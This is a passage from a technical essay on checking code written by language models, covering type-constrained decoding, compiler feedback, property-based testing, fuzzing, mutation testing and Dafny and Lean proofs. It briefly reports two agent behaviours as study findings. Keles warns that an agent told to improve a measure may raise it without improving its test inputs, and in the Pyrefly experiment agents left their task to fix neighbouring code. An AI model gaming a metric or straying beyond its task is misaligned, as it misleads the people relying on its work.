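In one example, the model has written a function as far as `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` expects text. The engine bars a semicolon, which would break the syntax; `ber`, which would produce the undeclared name `number`; and `()`, because a number can't be called as a function. It also bars `, 10)`, which CodeLlama 34B wrote without these constraints, because that would pass `num` to `parseInt` as a number. It allows `.toString()`, which converts `num` to text.

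The engine decides this by searching a graph in which each node is a type and each operation leads from one type to another. From "number", the member `toString` leads to "function that returns text", and calling that function leads to "text", so the required type can be reached. Some operations can produce ever more complicated types, so the engine skips unlikely types to keep the search finite. This excludes some valid programs, but any program the decoder finishes is well-typed under the rules the engine implements.

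Across six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, the method reduced compile errors by an average of 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP when the models wrote functions from descriptions. Perfect syntax checking alone would have removed only 9% and 5%. The share of functions that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, for instance from 79.6% to 81.8% for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval. When the models repaired programs that didn't compile, the relative gain was 37%. Most of the remaining compile errors came from runs that never finished because the model fell into a loop after the engine barred its most likely token.

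However, the experiment favoured the method by giving it a second attempt that the unconstrained model didn't get. To make up for TypeScript features that the engine lacked, the researchers kept every unconstrained program that compiled and regenerated only the failures under constraints. A program that doesn't compile can't pass its tests, so the second attempt could only raise the score.

### When constraints do harm

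Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, reran the comparison with the same six models but constrained every program from the start. Unconstrained decoding produced more working functions in every configuration, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in two of them. With little randomness in the sampling, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval without constraints and 72.3% with them.

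The main cause was valid code that the engine couldn't handle. For one problem, a model started to write a call to `isPalindrome`, a helper function to be defined further down. TypeScript allows such forward references, but the engine didn't support them. After writing `is`, the model had to complete the name of an existing function and produced `isNaN`, which tests for something else, so the program compiled but gave wrong answers. The engine rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model wrote without constraints. When a filter wrongly rejects a program, the model has to try again, but a false rejection during decoding pushes the model into code that it would hardly ever write.

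A type-constrained decoder can correctly reject code too late for the model to fix the cause. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that declared a variable as constant and later tried to change it. The decoder bars the change, but the model can't go back and alter the declaration, so it tends to fill the space with comments or useless code. ChopChop's type rules avoid barring any well-typed program within a small part of TypeScript, but they let some dead ends through. Over 360 runs with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, they raised the number of programs that compiled from 214 to 274. The tool by Mündler and colleagues reached 337 because it covers more of the language.

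Constraints work better when they match the language exactly. Biagiola and colleagues tested this with TOML, a simple format for configuration files. A complete grammar raised the share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1% for a model with 2 billion parameters, but only from 40.3% to 41.3% for one with 32 billion, and made no difference for one with 80 billion. When they removed one option from the grammar, the space before an equals sign, the largest model's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%. Constrained decoding is therefore most useful for small models and simple formats. It also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which vendors of the strongest models generally don't offer in full. *AGDecode* (2026) explores richer constraints, using grammars that also include rules about context and meaning.

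### Compiler errors before the file is finished

The method of Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues avoids several of these problems. While the model is still writing, a small program closes the open brackets, fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and sends the result to the ordinary Rust compiler. If compilation fails, the model receives the error message and its partial code, then starts again. The model can therefore change earlier lines, and the method works with commercial models.

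The design aims never to reject unfinished code that could still become valid, and the researchers proved that it achieves this for a small core language modelled on Rust. As a result, it catches some errors late. For instance, it can't immediately reject a call to an undefined function, because the function might be defined later.

Across seven models and two kinds of task, 65.9% of programs failed to compile without feedback. Returning errors after each complete program cut this to 20.7%, and adding feedback during writing cut it to 13.1%. Averaged the same way, unit-test pass rates were 26%, 60% and 63%. Most of the benefit came from returning errors after each complete program, which any team can do with an existing compiler. Earlier feedback added a few points and saved time because the model generated less code for files that could not compile.

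### Do typed languages help coding agents?

GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) argues that types help AI fit new code into existing projects, and notes that TypeScript had become the most used language on GitHub by August 2025. GitHub also attributes this growth partly to popular frameworks that set up new projects in TypeScript by default. A language's popularity doesn't show that agents make fewer mistakes in it.

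Comparisons between languages conflict. In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Endoh had the agent build a very simple version of Git, the version-control program, in 13 languages. Ruby, Python and JavaScript, which don't require type declarations, were the fastest, cheapest and most stable. Statically typed languages, whose compilers check types before the program runs, took 1.4 to 2.6 times as long and cost correspondingly more. InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* (2026) reports that the experiment had 600 runs and that Endoh is one of Ruby's developers. But types have little chance to help in a small program written from scratch. They matter more when a change in one part of a large system breaks another part that the agent hasn't read.

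*LoLBench* (2026) does use large systems. It measures how many of the tests that failed before a change pass after it, averaged over 28 agents:

| Language | Target tests passed |
|---|---|
| C/C++ | 48.5% |
| Rust | 46.3% |
| Python | 31.7% |
| TypeScript | 21.7% |
| Go | 13.5% |
| Java | 6.0% |

Statically typed languages rank both first and last in the table. The tasks differ between languages, so the rankings may reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than the languages themselves.

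Another worry is that models have seen less code in strict languages. Mündler and colleagues cite tests in which 40–60% of models' OCaml and Haskell programs failed to compile, against 18–39% for Rust. Those models are now old, and scarce training code can't be the whole explanation. *Why Elixir is the best language for AI* (Valim, 2026) cites a Tencent study in which Elixir had the highest completion rate of 20 languages, although it is far less common than Python. Valim created Elixir and so has an interest in the result.

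Comparisons within a single project avoid some of these difficulties. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) follows a company codebase before and after a switch from Claude Opus to a locally run GLM model. The share of commits (saved changes) that were fixes rose from 48.4% to 86.8% in Python, but only from 41.7% to 63.3% in TypeScript. The study attributes the smaller rise to the TypeScript compiler exposing some of the local model's errors before they were committed. That is plausible, but the work itself may also have changed between the two periods.

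Pyrefly's experiment compared agents working only in Python, with and without a type checker. In well-typed code, the checker raised the success rate from about 80% to 84% and reduced the number of steps. In code with few type annotations, it did not help meaningfully, and agents left their task to fix type errors in neighbouring code. The two sets of tasks also used different checkers and models, so the quality of the types may not explain the whole difference.

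Adding precise types to the parts of a project that agents edit most gives the checker more to catch. This has better support than rewriting a working project in another language for an agent's sake, which the evidence here doesn't justify. For a new payment system, where accepting faulty code is expensive, a check that covers every input is worth a slower and more expensive agent run. It probably isn't worth it for a script that somebody will run once and delete.

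## Property-based tests and fuzzers

A type checker covers every run of a program, but it can't check whether the shares of a payment add up. A test can, by running the code and examining the result, but only for the inputs it tries. In an example-based test, the developer lists those inputs by hand. *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines* (Keefer, 2026), a talk from the testing company Antithesis, shows such a test for a registry whose user limit is set to three. The test adds Alice, Bob and Charlie, confirms that all three are present, and then confirms that the registry rejects David. The developer intends the test to represent any limit and any users, but a registry that ignores its setting and always stops at three would pass.

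In a property-based test, the developer states the general rule and a library makes up the inputs. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for Haskell. Hypothesis is a widely used equivalent for Python. The developer writes an input generator, which draws random inputs of the right form, and a property that should hold for all of them. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, express the claim under test as

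for all x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here f is the program, pre(x) means that x is an allowed input, and P is the property. The library checks the claim on a sample of the allowed inputs.

### A test for the payment function

In Hypothesis, a test of `split` could look like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(
    total=st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=1_000_000),
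    weights=st.lists(st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=100),
                     min_size=1, max_size=20),
)
def test_split(total, weights):
    shares = split(total, weights)
    assert len(shares) == len(weights)
    assert sum(shares) == total
    for share, weight in zip(shares, weights):
        assert abs(share * sum(weights) - total * weight) <= sum(weights)
```

The input generator after `@given` draws a total of up to 10,000 dollars and between 1 and 20 weights. The assertions check that there is one share per payee, that the shares add up to the total, and that each share is within one cent of the exact proportion. The last line multiplies both sides by the sum of the weights to avoid rounding in the test itself.

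The version of `split` that rounds each share separately fails almost at once. With three payees and varied weights, about a quarter of totals trigger the fault, and with more payees the proportion is higher. The first failing input might be 734,912 cents divided among 14 people, which tells a reader very little. Hypothesis therefore shrinks it. It tries simpler variants, such as a shorter list or smaller numbers, keeps any that still fail, and repeats until it finds nothing simpler. It then reports

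`total=1, weights=[1, 1]`

This is one cent between two equal payees. Each exact share is half a cent, Python rounds both to zero, and the cent disappears.

Shrinking has to respect the rules for allowed inputs, or it might "simplify" this case to an empty list of payees. In QuickCheck, each type of input has its own shrinking function. Hypothesis instead records the random choices it used to build the input, simplifies them, and rebuilds the input. Keles (2026) explains in *Ephyra* that the input generator then also serves as the shrinker, so the developer doesn't have to write a separate one.

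The version that gives the whole remainder to the last payee fails too, and the test reports `total=2, weights=[1, 1, 1]`, for which it pays 0, 0 and 2 cents. A version that passes spreads the remainder over several payees:

```python
def split(total, weights):
    s = sum(weights)
    shares = [total * w // s for w in weights]
    for i in range(total - sum(shares)):
        shares[i] += 1
    return shares
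```

When valid inputs are hard to generate directly, the developer can generate a wider range and tell the library to discard the invalid ones. QuickCheck's test loop counts discards separately from passes, and the developer should look at both numbers, because a test that discards nearly every input has checked very little.

### Sequences of operations

Some faults appear only after a particular series of steps. A stateful test generates a random sequence of operations, such as "take a payment", "split it" and "refund it", and runs it on both the real system and a simple model of it, perhaps a dictionary of balances. The test compares the two after every step. If they differ, the testing library shrinks the sequence by dropping steps, so 40 operations may be reduced to a payment, a split and a refund.

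Random inputs also expose mistakes in the tests. Keefer generalises the registry test by drawing a random limit, enough random users to fill the registry, and one more user whom the registry must refuse. This version would fail a correct registry if the extra user had the same email address as somebody already registered, because the registry would rightly report that address as present. Hypothesis deliberately generates duplicates because they often cause trouble, so the developer would probably find the mistake soon.

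Timing is harder to randomise. Antithesis describes a fault in SQLite, a widely used database, that dated from 2010 but that its developers learned of only in 2026. It occurred only when two operations coincided within a very narrow window. The developers never reproduced it in ordinary use and had to add special code to SQLite to trigger it. A stateful test that generates the right operations may still never trigger such a fault if it doesn't control their timing.

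### Finding properties

Developers often struggle to think of a property beyond "the answer is right". Four kinds cover most cases.

| Kind of property | Example for a payment system | Faulty program that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant: a condition on a single result | The shares add up to the total | One that pays everything to the first payee |
| Round trip: undoing an operation restores the original | Saving a payment record and loading it again gives the same record | One that saves the wrong format and also reads the wrong format |
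| Agreement with a slow reference | A fast batch version gives the same shares as a simple version with exact fractions | One with the same misunderstanding as the reference |
| Metamorphic relation: a known link between two runs | Doubling every weight leaves the shares unchanged | One that rounds each share separately |

Because each kind misses different faults, a test should usually combine two or more.

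A metamorphic relation is useful when nobody knows the correct output of any single run, such as the result of a complicated query on a random database. In SQL, a condition is true, false or unknown for each row, so three queries that select the true, false and unknown rows must together return the whole table. Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su turned this into a general test for database systems, which has found many bugs. A relation that sounds reasonable can still reject correct code. For example, "Reordering the payees doesn't change what anyone receives" would reject the correct `split` above, which gives the odd cent to whoever comes first.

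Comparing two implementations, as with a pseudo-oracle, is also called differential testing. Keles used it to check Rust rewrites of old command-line programs against the originals.

Documentation is another good source of properties. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) told their agent to test only properties explicitly supported by the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code uses it. Even so, the agent wrote a test that required a function for calculating the date of Easter to always return a Sunday. The function sometimes returns another day when the user asks for a date in the Julian calendar, and the maintainers replied that this was intended, though confusing.

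### What a run of passes establishes

If a fault shows up on one in 1,000 generated inputs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is 0.999^n, which is about 90% for 100 runs and 5% for 3,000. Hypothesis makes 100 runs by default, so it will usually miss a fault this rare.

The calculation also works backwards. If n runs have all passed, the highest failure rate q that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

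(1 − q)^n = 0.05

and for large n this gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean run of 100 inputs thus shows only that fewer than about 3% of inputs fail. Hypothesis favours awkward values such as zero and avoids repeats, so its draws aren't strictly independent and the figure is approximate.

More importantly, the bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test's. Suppose a model translates `split` into Java and multiplies the total by the weight in 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. A payment of 500,000 dollars with a weight of 50 gives a product of 2.5 billion cents, which overflows and makes the result wrong. The test above draws totals of up to a million cents and weights of up to 100, so the product never exceeds 100 million and the Java version would pass even a billion runs.

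This also determines the false acceptance rate, a. A wrong candidate that fails on a share q of inputs passes n runs with probability (1 − q)^n, so a is the average of this over the generator's wrong candidates. If half of them fail on 5% of inputs and half on 0.01%, then a is about 50% after 100 runs and 18% after 10,000. Candidates that fail only outside the input generator's range pass no matter how many runs there are, so widening the range is often a better use of an engineer's time than adding runs.

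The number of runs needed to find a fault grows in proportion to its rarity, so a fault triggered by one input in a million takes about three million runs. Theorem, a formal methods company, proposes combining random testing with partial evaluation, which computes in advance everything that doesn't depend on the input. Theorem says the computation needed then grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so finding a one-in-a-million fault would take about twice as much computation as finding a one-in-a-thousand fault. Its demonstration covers a single known bug.

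In a repair loop, it is sensible to test the code on a few hundred generated inputs after each edit, and on many thousands, with a new random seed, before accepting the candidate. The build server should record the seed and add every shrunken counterexample to a permanent list that it tries first in each later run.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on a very large number of inputs in the hope of crashing it. Purely random bytes rarely get far, because most programs reject them immediately. A coverage-guided fuzzer learns from what each input reaches:

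1. It starts with a few sample inputs, such as small valid image files.
2. It picks one and changes it at random, for instance by flipping a bit, deleting a block or joining two files.
3. It runs the program, while counters that the compiler has inserted record which branches of the code execute.
4. If the input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes.
5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input and reports it.

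Suppose a program checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time and stops at the first mismatch. Random guessing gets all four right about once in 4 billion attempts. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first input with one correct byte and builds on it to get two, then three, then four, so it needs only thousands of attempts.

The fuzzer produces bytes, so a developer has to write a harness, a short program that turns the bytes into a call to the code under test. For `split`, the harness might read the first four bytes as the total and each remaining byte as a weight. The fuzzer would soon try weights that are all zero and crash the function with a division by zero. If every caller guarantees positive weights, this is a false alarm, and the harness should exclude such inputs. The missing cent doesn't cause a crash, so the fuzzer could catch it only if the developer added the assertions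 from the property-based test to the harness.

Running a fuzzer for longer soon stops helping. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that half the targets tested with Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes. Jazzer exploited the same 8 of 54 vulnerabilities whether it ran on 3 cores for 12 hours or 50 cores for 24 hours, a 33-fold difference in computing time. The other vulnerabilities required structured inputs that random changes almost never produce, such as a valid archive containing a malicious path.

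### Crashes and sanitizers as an oracle

A fuzzer needs no specification because a crash is evidence of a fault in any program. But many memory errors don't cause a crash. For example, a C program that reads past the end of an array may use whatever data is there and keep running.

A sanitizer makes such errors visible. AddressSanitizer, for example, is a compiler option that adds a check before every memory access. It surrounds each block of memory with forbidden bytes and marks the block itself as forbidden once the program releases it. If the program touches forbidden memory, AddressSanitizer stops it with a detailed log. No correct program reads memory it has already released, so this oracle also works for any program.

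These reports are unusually reliable. In autumn 2026, an Anthropic scanner sent 372 of them to the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, each with a way to reproduce the crash and an AddressSanitizer log. *Myths in R2Land*, the maintainer's account (pancake, 2026), reports no false positives. The maintainer had fuzzed the same code with the same sanitizer for years. The sanitizer could recognise all of these errors, but the earlier fuzzing had not produced the inputs that trigger them.

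The absence of a crash is much weaker evidence. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University experiment in which coding agents patched 112 real security bugs. The newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but only about 61% of its patches passed the tests the maintainers wrote for their own fix. So about a third of the patches that a crash test would accept were wrong or incomplete by the maintainers' standard. Two patches for a bug in PHP both stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests. One corrected the logic, but the other raised an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle.

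A harness can also be the starting point for a proof that covers all inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes this approach and covers 123 libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries come from Google's OSS-Fuzz project.

### Mutation testing

Code coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests execute, is weak evidence that the tests would detect a mistake. A test that calls `split` and ignores the result can execute every line. Mutation testing measures detection directly. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite rejects. A team needs planted faults to estimate *a*, and mutation testing automates the planting.

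Take the correct `split` above and three mutants:

- One adds 2 cents instead of 1 in the last loop.
- One gives every leftover cent to the first payee, by changing `shares[i]` to `shares[0]`.
- One ignores the weights, by changing `total * w // s` to `total // len(weights)`.

Suppose an example-based test splits 101 cents between two equal payees and expects 51 and 50. It executes every line of the function but rejects only the first mutant. A property-based test that checks only the sum also rejects only the first, no matter how many times it runs. Adding the one-cent limit makes it reject all three, so the mutants that survived the sum check show which property was missing.

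A fourth mutant might hand out the leftover cents starting from the end of the list. The property-based test correctly accepts it, since the specification doesn't define who gets them, but the example-based test rejects it only because it expects 51 and 50 in that order. Someone has to identify such mutants and exclude them from the score, which is the main work in mutation testing.

In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, Vikram and Sunshine (2023) graded tests written by language models by checking whether they detected mutants. Each mutant broke a property stated in a library's documentation. The best model, GPT-4, produced correct tests for 21% of the documented properties. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, reports that Meta now uses the mutation score, rather than coverage, as feedback for a model that writes tests. That seems better,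 because a model can raise coverage without adding any useful assertions.

### Properties for model-written code

Keefer's talk presents three experiments that use property-based tests to check a language model's code. In the first, Keefer asked for the fastest possible solver for bin packing (fitting items into as few containers as possible). He wanted an exact solver but hadn't said so, and the model wrote a fast approximate one, which can use more containers than necessary. A test makes this requirement explicit by comparing the result with that of a slow reference solver, on up to 15 items and containers of size 10 or less. However, the test passes only if the two packings are identical, and there are often several equally good ones. A better test would check that the packing is valid and uses the same number of containers as the reference.

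In the second experiment, the model had to convert a user record to text without the standard library, and the property was that converting the text back would return the original record. This short specification covers many awkward cases, such as names that contain quotation marks. In the third experiment, the model also wrote the properties. Keefer calls such tests almost pure upside, arguing that at worst they waste time on a property that didn't need to hold. But a weak property can also create false confidence, particularly when the same model has written both the code and the test. Keefer gives no success rates in the talk and concedes that all three tasks had specifications that were easy to write down.

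Maaz and colleagues measured how often model-written properties find real bugs in existing code. They prompted Claude Opus 4.1 to read a Python module, propose properties, write Hypothesis tests, and examine each failure before reporting it. It produced 984 bug reports across 933 modules from 100 packages, at a cost of $5,474. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be worth reporting. Of the 21 reports that a model had given the top score, 18 were valid.

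One of the bugs was in NumPy, the main numerical library for Python. A function that should return only non-negative random numbers occasionally returned a negative one because of rounding. In another bug, a function for splitting a dictionary into pieces returned the first piece over and over. A property-based test exposed this bug by checking that the pieces recombined into the original.

The paper reports a cost of $9.93 per valid bug, but its sample came from the 80% of reports that a model scored highest. If none of the other 20% were valid, the cost would be about $12.40. The reviewers agreed only moderately before they discussed the cases, so they found it hard to tell whether a violated property was a bug, even with the code in front of them.

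A year later, Naziri and colleagues used almost the same prompt, mainly with Claude Opus 5, on ten much harder targets, including the PostgreSQL database, the GCC and Clang compilers, and OpenSSH, which handles remote logins. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated reports that others had made independently. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and the rest awaited an answer. The documentation stated the property in 78% of the tests, and 41% of the oracles compared the output with another run or another implementation.

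Naziri and colleagues also compared the agent with specialised fuzzers. On the two compilers, the fuzzers MetaMut and GrayC found 23 and 4 crashes and the agent found 4, with none in common. The fuzzers reached more of the compilers' code, but most of the agent's bugs across the ten programs were wrong results, which a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would have missed. They suggest combining the two, with the fuzzer supplying inputs and the model supplying properties from the documentation. Some documented behaviour was difficult to check with either method because the program doesn't display it. For example, the only way to test how the scheduler cronie had read a line of its configuration was to push cronie past one of its limits.

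Keles had agents write the input generators as well. The resulting library, Ephyra, tests each generator on 10,000 inputs by default, checking that they are valid and stay valid when shrunk. In one experiment, agents tested five systems for about eight hours each and found 80 verified bugs for $330, or about $4 per bug. The property tested was agreement with an older program for three of the systems and a set of relations between database queries for the other two. Across all its experiments, Ephyra has found 349 bugs in 14 systems, including 63 in SQLite and 2 in Cedar, a formally verified policy engine. Keles warns that an agent told to improve some measure of its inputs, such as variety, may raise the measure without making the inputs better at finding bugs.

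### Counterexamples as feedback

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts property-based testing inside a repair loop. Its Property-Generated Solver has two roles, and any language model can fill either one. The first writes the program, and the second proposes five properties from the problem description, turns them into code, and drops any that contradict the example tests supplied with the problem. The second role then generates 64 test inputs, runs the program, and returns the simplest input that violates a property, and the property's name. The loop runs for up to five rounds.

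The table gives the share of problems solved with Claude Sonnet 4. Code-T uses model-written tests to choose among several programs. "Best rival" is the strongest other method the paper reports for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Single attempt | Code-T | Best rival | PGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 97.2% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.1% | 68.2% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| CodeContests | 42.1% | 44.3% | 49.9% | 55.9% |

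Part of the gain over a single attempt comes from having more attempts, as with any repair loop. The margin over the best competing method is a fairer measure of what the properties add. That margin is modest except on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems.

Two smaller experiments isolate the effect of the feedback. In the first, the model was shown the same failure either as an input with its expected and actual outputs or as a violation of a general rule. On the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, showing the input and outputs raised the success rate from 28.1% to 32.0%, while showing the rule violation raised it to 36.2%. In the second, He and colleagues varied which counterexample the model saw. On the easiest LiveCodeBench problems, the counterexample with the fewest tokens improved the score by 13.2 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for the one with the most tokens.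 On HumanEval and MBPP, the difference between the two was less than one point. Shrinking counterexamples therefore helps models as well as people, but mainly where inputs can get long.

PGS also provides a rough estimate of how many wrong programs such properties catch. In one test, 25.3% of the initial programs ran but gave wrong answers. With the property checks inserted, about half of these stopped with a failed assertion, while the other half (12.6% of all programs) gave wrong answers without violating any property. A false acceptance rate of around 50% is useful in a loop that tries to improve a program, but far too high for a final check before money is transferred.

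### Twenty-one logic bugs

A logic bug breaks a rule about what the software should do, often an unwritten one. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a language model to find these bugs and concludes that the simplest work best. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* gives the details.

The benchmark consisted of 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine in SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and three in zstd and one in Brotli, both compression programs. Claude Mythos 5 received the source code from before each fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, with three runs per bug. An input counted as a rediscovery if the program gave a different result before and after the fix. The model had only the code in the "blind" trials, and also had the rule that the bug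 violated in the "informed" trials.

| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Fuzzing assisted by the model | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

Symbolic execution runs a program on formulas instead of concrete values and uses a solver to find an input that would lead to a given outcome. In the informed trials, the model identified 13 bugs while reading the code to apply this method, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only 2 of them.

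The blind result for fuzzing isn't surprising, since a fuzzer can't detect a wrong answer without a rule. In the informed setting, fuzzing found only one bug even with the rule, so it must also have failed to produce the right inputs or to turn the rule into a working check. These programs accept highly structured inputs, such as database queries and compressed files, and a violation may occur only when an input combines several unusual features. That fits Team Atlanta's finding that extra computing time hardly helps.

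But the sample was unfavourable to fuzzers. SQLite's developers have fuzzed it heavily for years, so the remaining bugs were mostly ones that fuzzers miss. Newly generated code hasn't been fuzzed, so a fuzzer may find many bugs in it. The result also doesn't apply to every kind of random testing. Ephyra's 63 SQLite bugs came from random inputs too, but it used input generators designed for databases and checked for properties that a wrong answer would violate.

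The review scores may also partly reflect memory, because Opus 5 and later models could recall 8 to 10 of the 10 bugs disclosed through 2024 without seeing any code. In blind review, the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 5 of the 9 bugs that no model recalled and 10 of the other 12. That is still a large improvement on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found none of the 9. The scoring also didn't penalize false alarms, and it relied on the fixed version of the program, which someone checking new code doesn't have.

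Code review by a model is also not deterministic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* describes a test in which three leading models examined the same three libraries. All three reported only one of the 121 potential issues, and 100 came from a single model. Each model ran only once, so some of the disagreement may be variation between runs. Model review can be expensive too. Lebar (2026), in *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, spent more than 10,000 dollars in an afternoon on agents that read the LLVM compiler's code, and got hundreds of plausible bugs.

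Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, which combines a model reviewer with a fuzzer. The model reads a program and adds assertions to the code for the rules the program seems to rely on. The fuzzer then tries to break them, and gets credit for inputs that come closer to a violation as well as for new coverage. If an assertion fails, either the program has a bug or the model has misunderstood it, and someone has to check which. On two benchmarks, Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading agent-based systems. This differs from the result on Anthropic's benchmark, perhaps partly because the fuzzer has a more specific goal.

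For a function like `split`, this suggests using a model's review to propose rules and suspicious inputs, but not to decide whether to accept the code. A suspicion becomes a reason to reject the code only once an input breaks a rule that a person has approved. The rule then goes into the property-based test and the input goes into the permanent list, so both can be used to check every later candidate with almost no extra work.

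## Machine-checked proofs of generated code

A property-based test leaves most possible payments untried, however many it generates. A formal proof can cover all of them, because it derives the property from the code by fixed logical rules instead of running the code on samples. A conventional program then checks the proof.

Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a verifier for Rust code, automate most of the search for a proof. The author writes conditions next to the code, and a solver tries to prove them. In Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or a model has to write the proof or at least guide it, and a small program called the kernel checks the result.

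### A contract for the payment function

In Dafny, a function's contract states what callers must supply and what the function guarantees in return. For `split`, it could look like this:

```dafny
function Sum(s: seq<int>): int {
  if |s| == 0 then 0 else s[0] + Sum(s[1..])
}

method Split(total: int, weights: seq<int>) returns (shares: seq<int>)
  requires total >= 0 && |weights| > 0
  requires forall w :: w in weights ==> w > 0
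  ensures |shares| == |weights|
  ensures Sum(shares) == total
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |weights| ==>
    -Sum(weights) <= shares[i] * Sum(weights) - total * weights[i] <= Sum(weights)
```

The `requires` lines are preconditions, and the `ensures` lines are postconditions. The postconditions match the three assertions in the property-based test. The test covered at most 20 payees and a million cents, but the contract has no upper limit on either.

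Dafny's verifier checks the function without running it. It translates the code and the contract into logical formulas called verification conditions and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. For each condition, Z3 searches for values that would make it false. If Z3 proves that none exist, the condition holds for every allowed input.

Suppose a model submits the version that rounds each share to the nearest cent. Its shares don't always add up to the total, so, as with the refinement type, no proof exists. Without the line numbers, Dafny's error reads:

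```
Error: a postcondition could not be proved on this return path
Related location: this is the postcondition that could not be proved
    ensures Sum(shares) == total
```

The message means only that Dafny couldn't find a proof, and it doesn't include an input that breaks the contract. Dafny prints the same message for a correct function if the solver lacks a hint it needs. A model in a repair loop may therefore change code that was already correct. Running the property-based test alongside the verifier helps distinguish the two cases. If the test finds a counterexample, the code is wrong, and if it finds none after many runs, the solver probably needs more hints.

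### The loop invariant

Most of those hints concern loops. A verifier can't follow a loop through every possible number of passes, so it examines one arbitrary pass and assumes nothing about the earlier ones except what the author has written down as an invariant. The correct `split` rounds every share down and then hands out the leftover cents one at a time. In Dafny, that second step is:

```dafny
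var leftover := total - Sum(shares);
for i := 0 to leftover
  invariant |shares| == |weights|
  invariant Sum(shares) == total - leftover + i
{
  shares := shares[i := shares[i] + 1];
}
```

The invariant that matters is the second one: after i passes, the shares add up to the total minus the cents still to hand out. The verifier checks it in three places:

1. Before the loop, i is 0, and Sum(shares) = total − leftover by the definition of `leftover`.
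2. If the invariant holds before a pass, it holds afterwards, because one share has grown by a cent and i has grown by 1.
3. When the loop ends, i equals `leftover`, so Sum(shares) = total, which is the postcondition.

Dafny also demands a proof that `shares[i]` exists on every pass, so there must never be more leftover cents than payees. The Python version relied on this without stating it. It is true because rounding down takes less than one cent from each of the n payees:

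leftover = Σ (total · wᵢ / S − ⌊total · wᵢ / S⌋) < n

Here S is the sum of the weights, and ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. A complete proof needs this fact, a short lemma that adding 1 to one element of a list adds 1 to its sum, and another invariant for the one-cent limit. Z3 may time out on parts of this proof, because no method can settle every question about products of unknown integers.

A model can safely write all these invariants and lemmas, because a false invariant makes verification fail and a useless one doesn't advance the proof. A person has to read only the contract.

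Dafny's `int` has no maximum value, but the integer types in most languages do. Verus verifies Rust code with Rust's own integer types, so it checks for overflow. The earlier Java `split` computed a 32-bit product that overflowed on large payments. Verus would reject a Rust version until the programmer limited the inputs in the contract or used a wider type.

### Proofs that a kernel checks

A solver such as Z3 is a large and complicated program, and a bug in it, or in Dafny's translation to formulas, could let a false claim through. Lean and Rocq follow the LCF design, in which only the kernel has to be right. Here is a small theorem in Lean about the last step of the payment:

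```lean
theorem all_paid (total paid leftover : Int)
    (h : paid = total - leftover) : paid + leftover = total := by
  omega
```

The theorem's hypothesis is that the amount paid so far equals the total minus the leftover, and its conclusion is that paying out the leftover reaches the total. `omega` is a tactic, a program that searches for a proof, here one about sums of integers. Lean treats the statement as a type and the proof as a value of that type, so the kernel checks the proof by checking its type. If the result in the theorem were `total + 1`, the tactic would fail, and the kernel would reject anything else a model wrote in its place. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel, including a model's output, "untrusted search".

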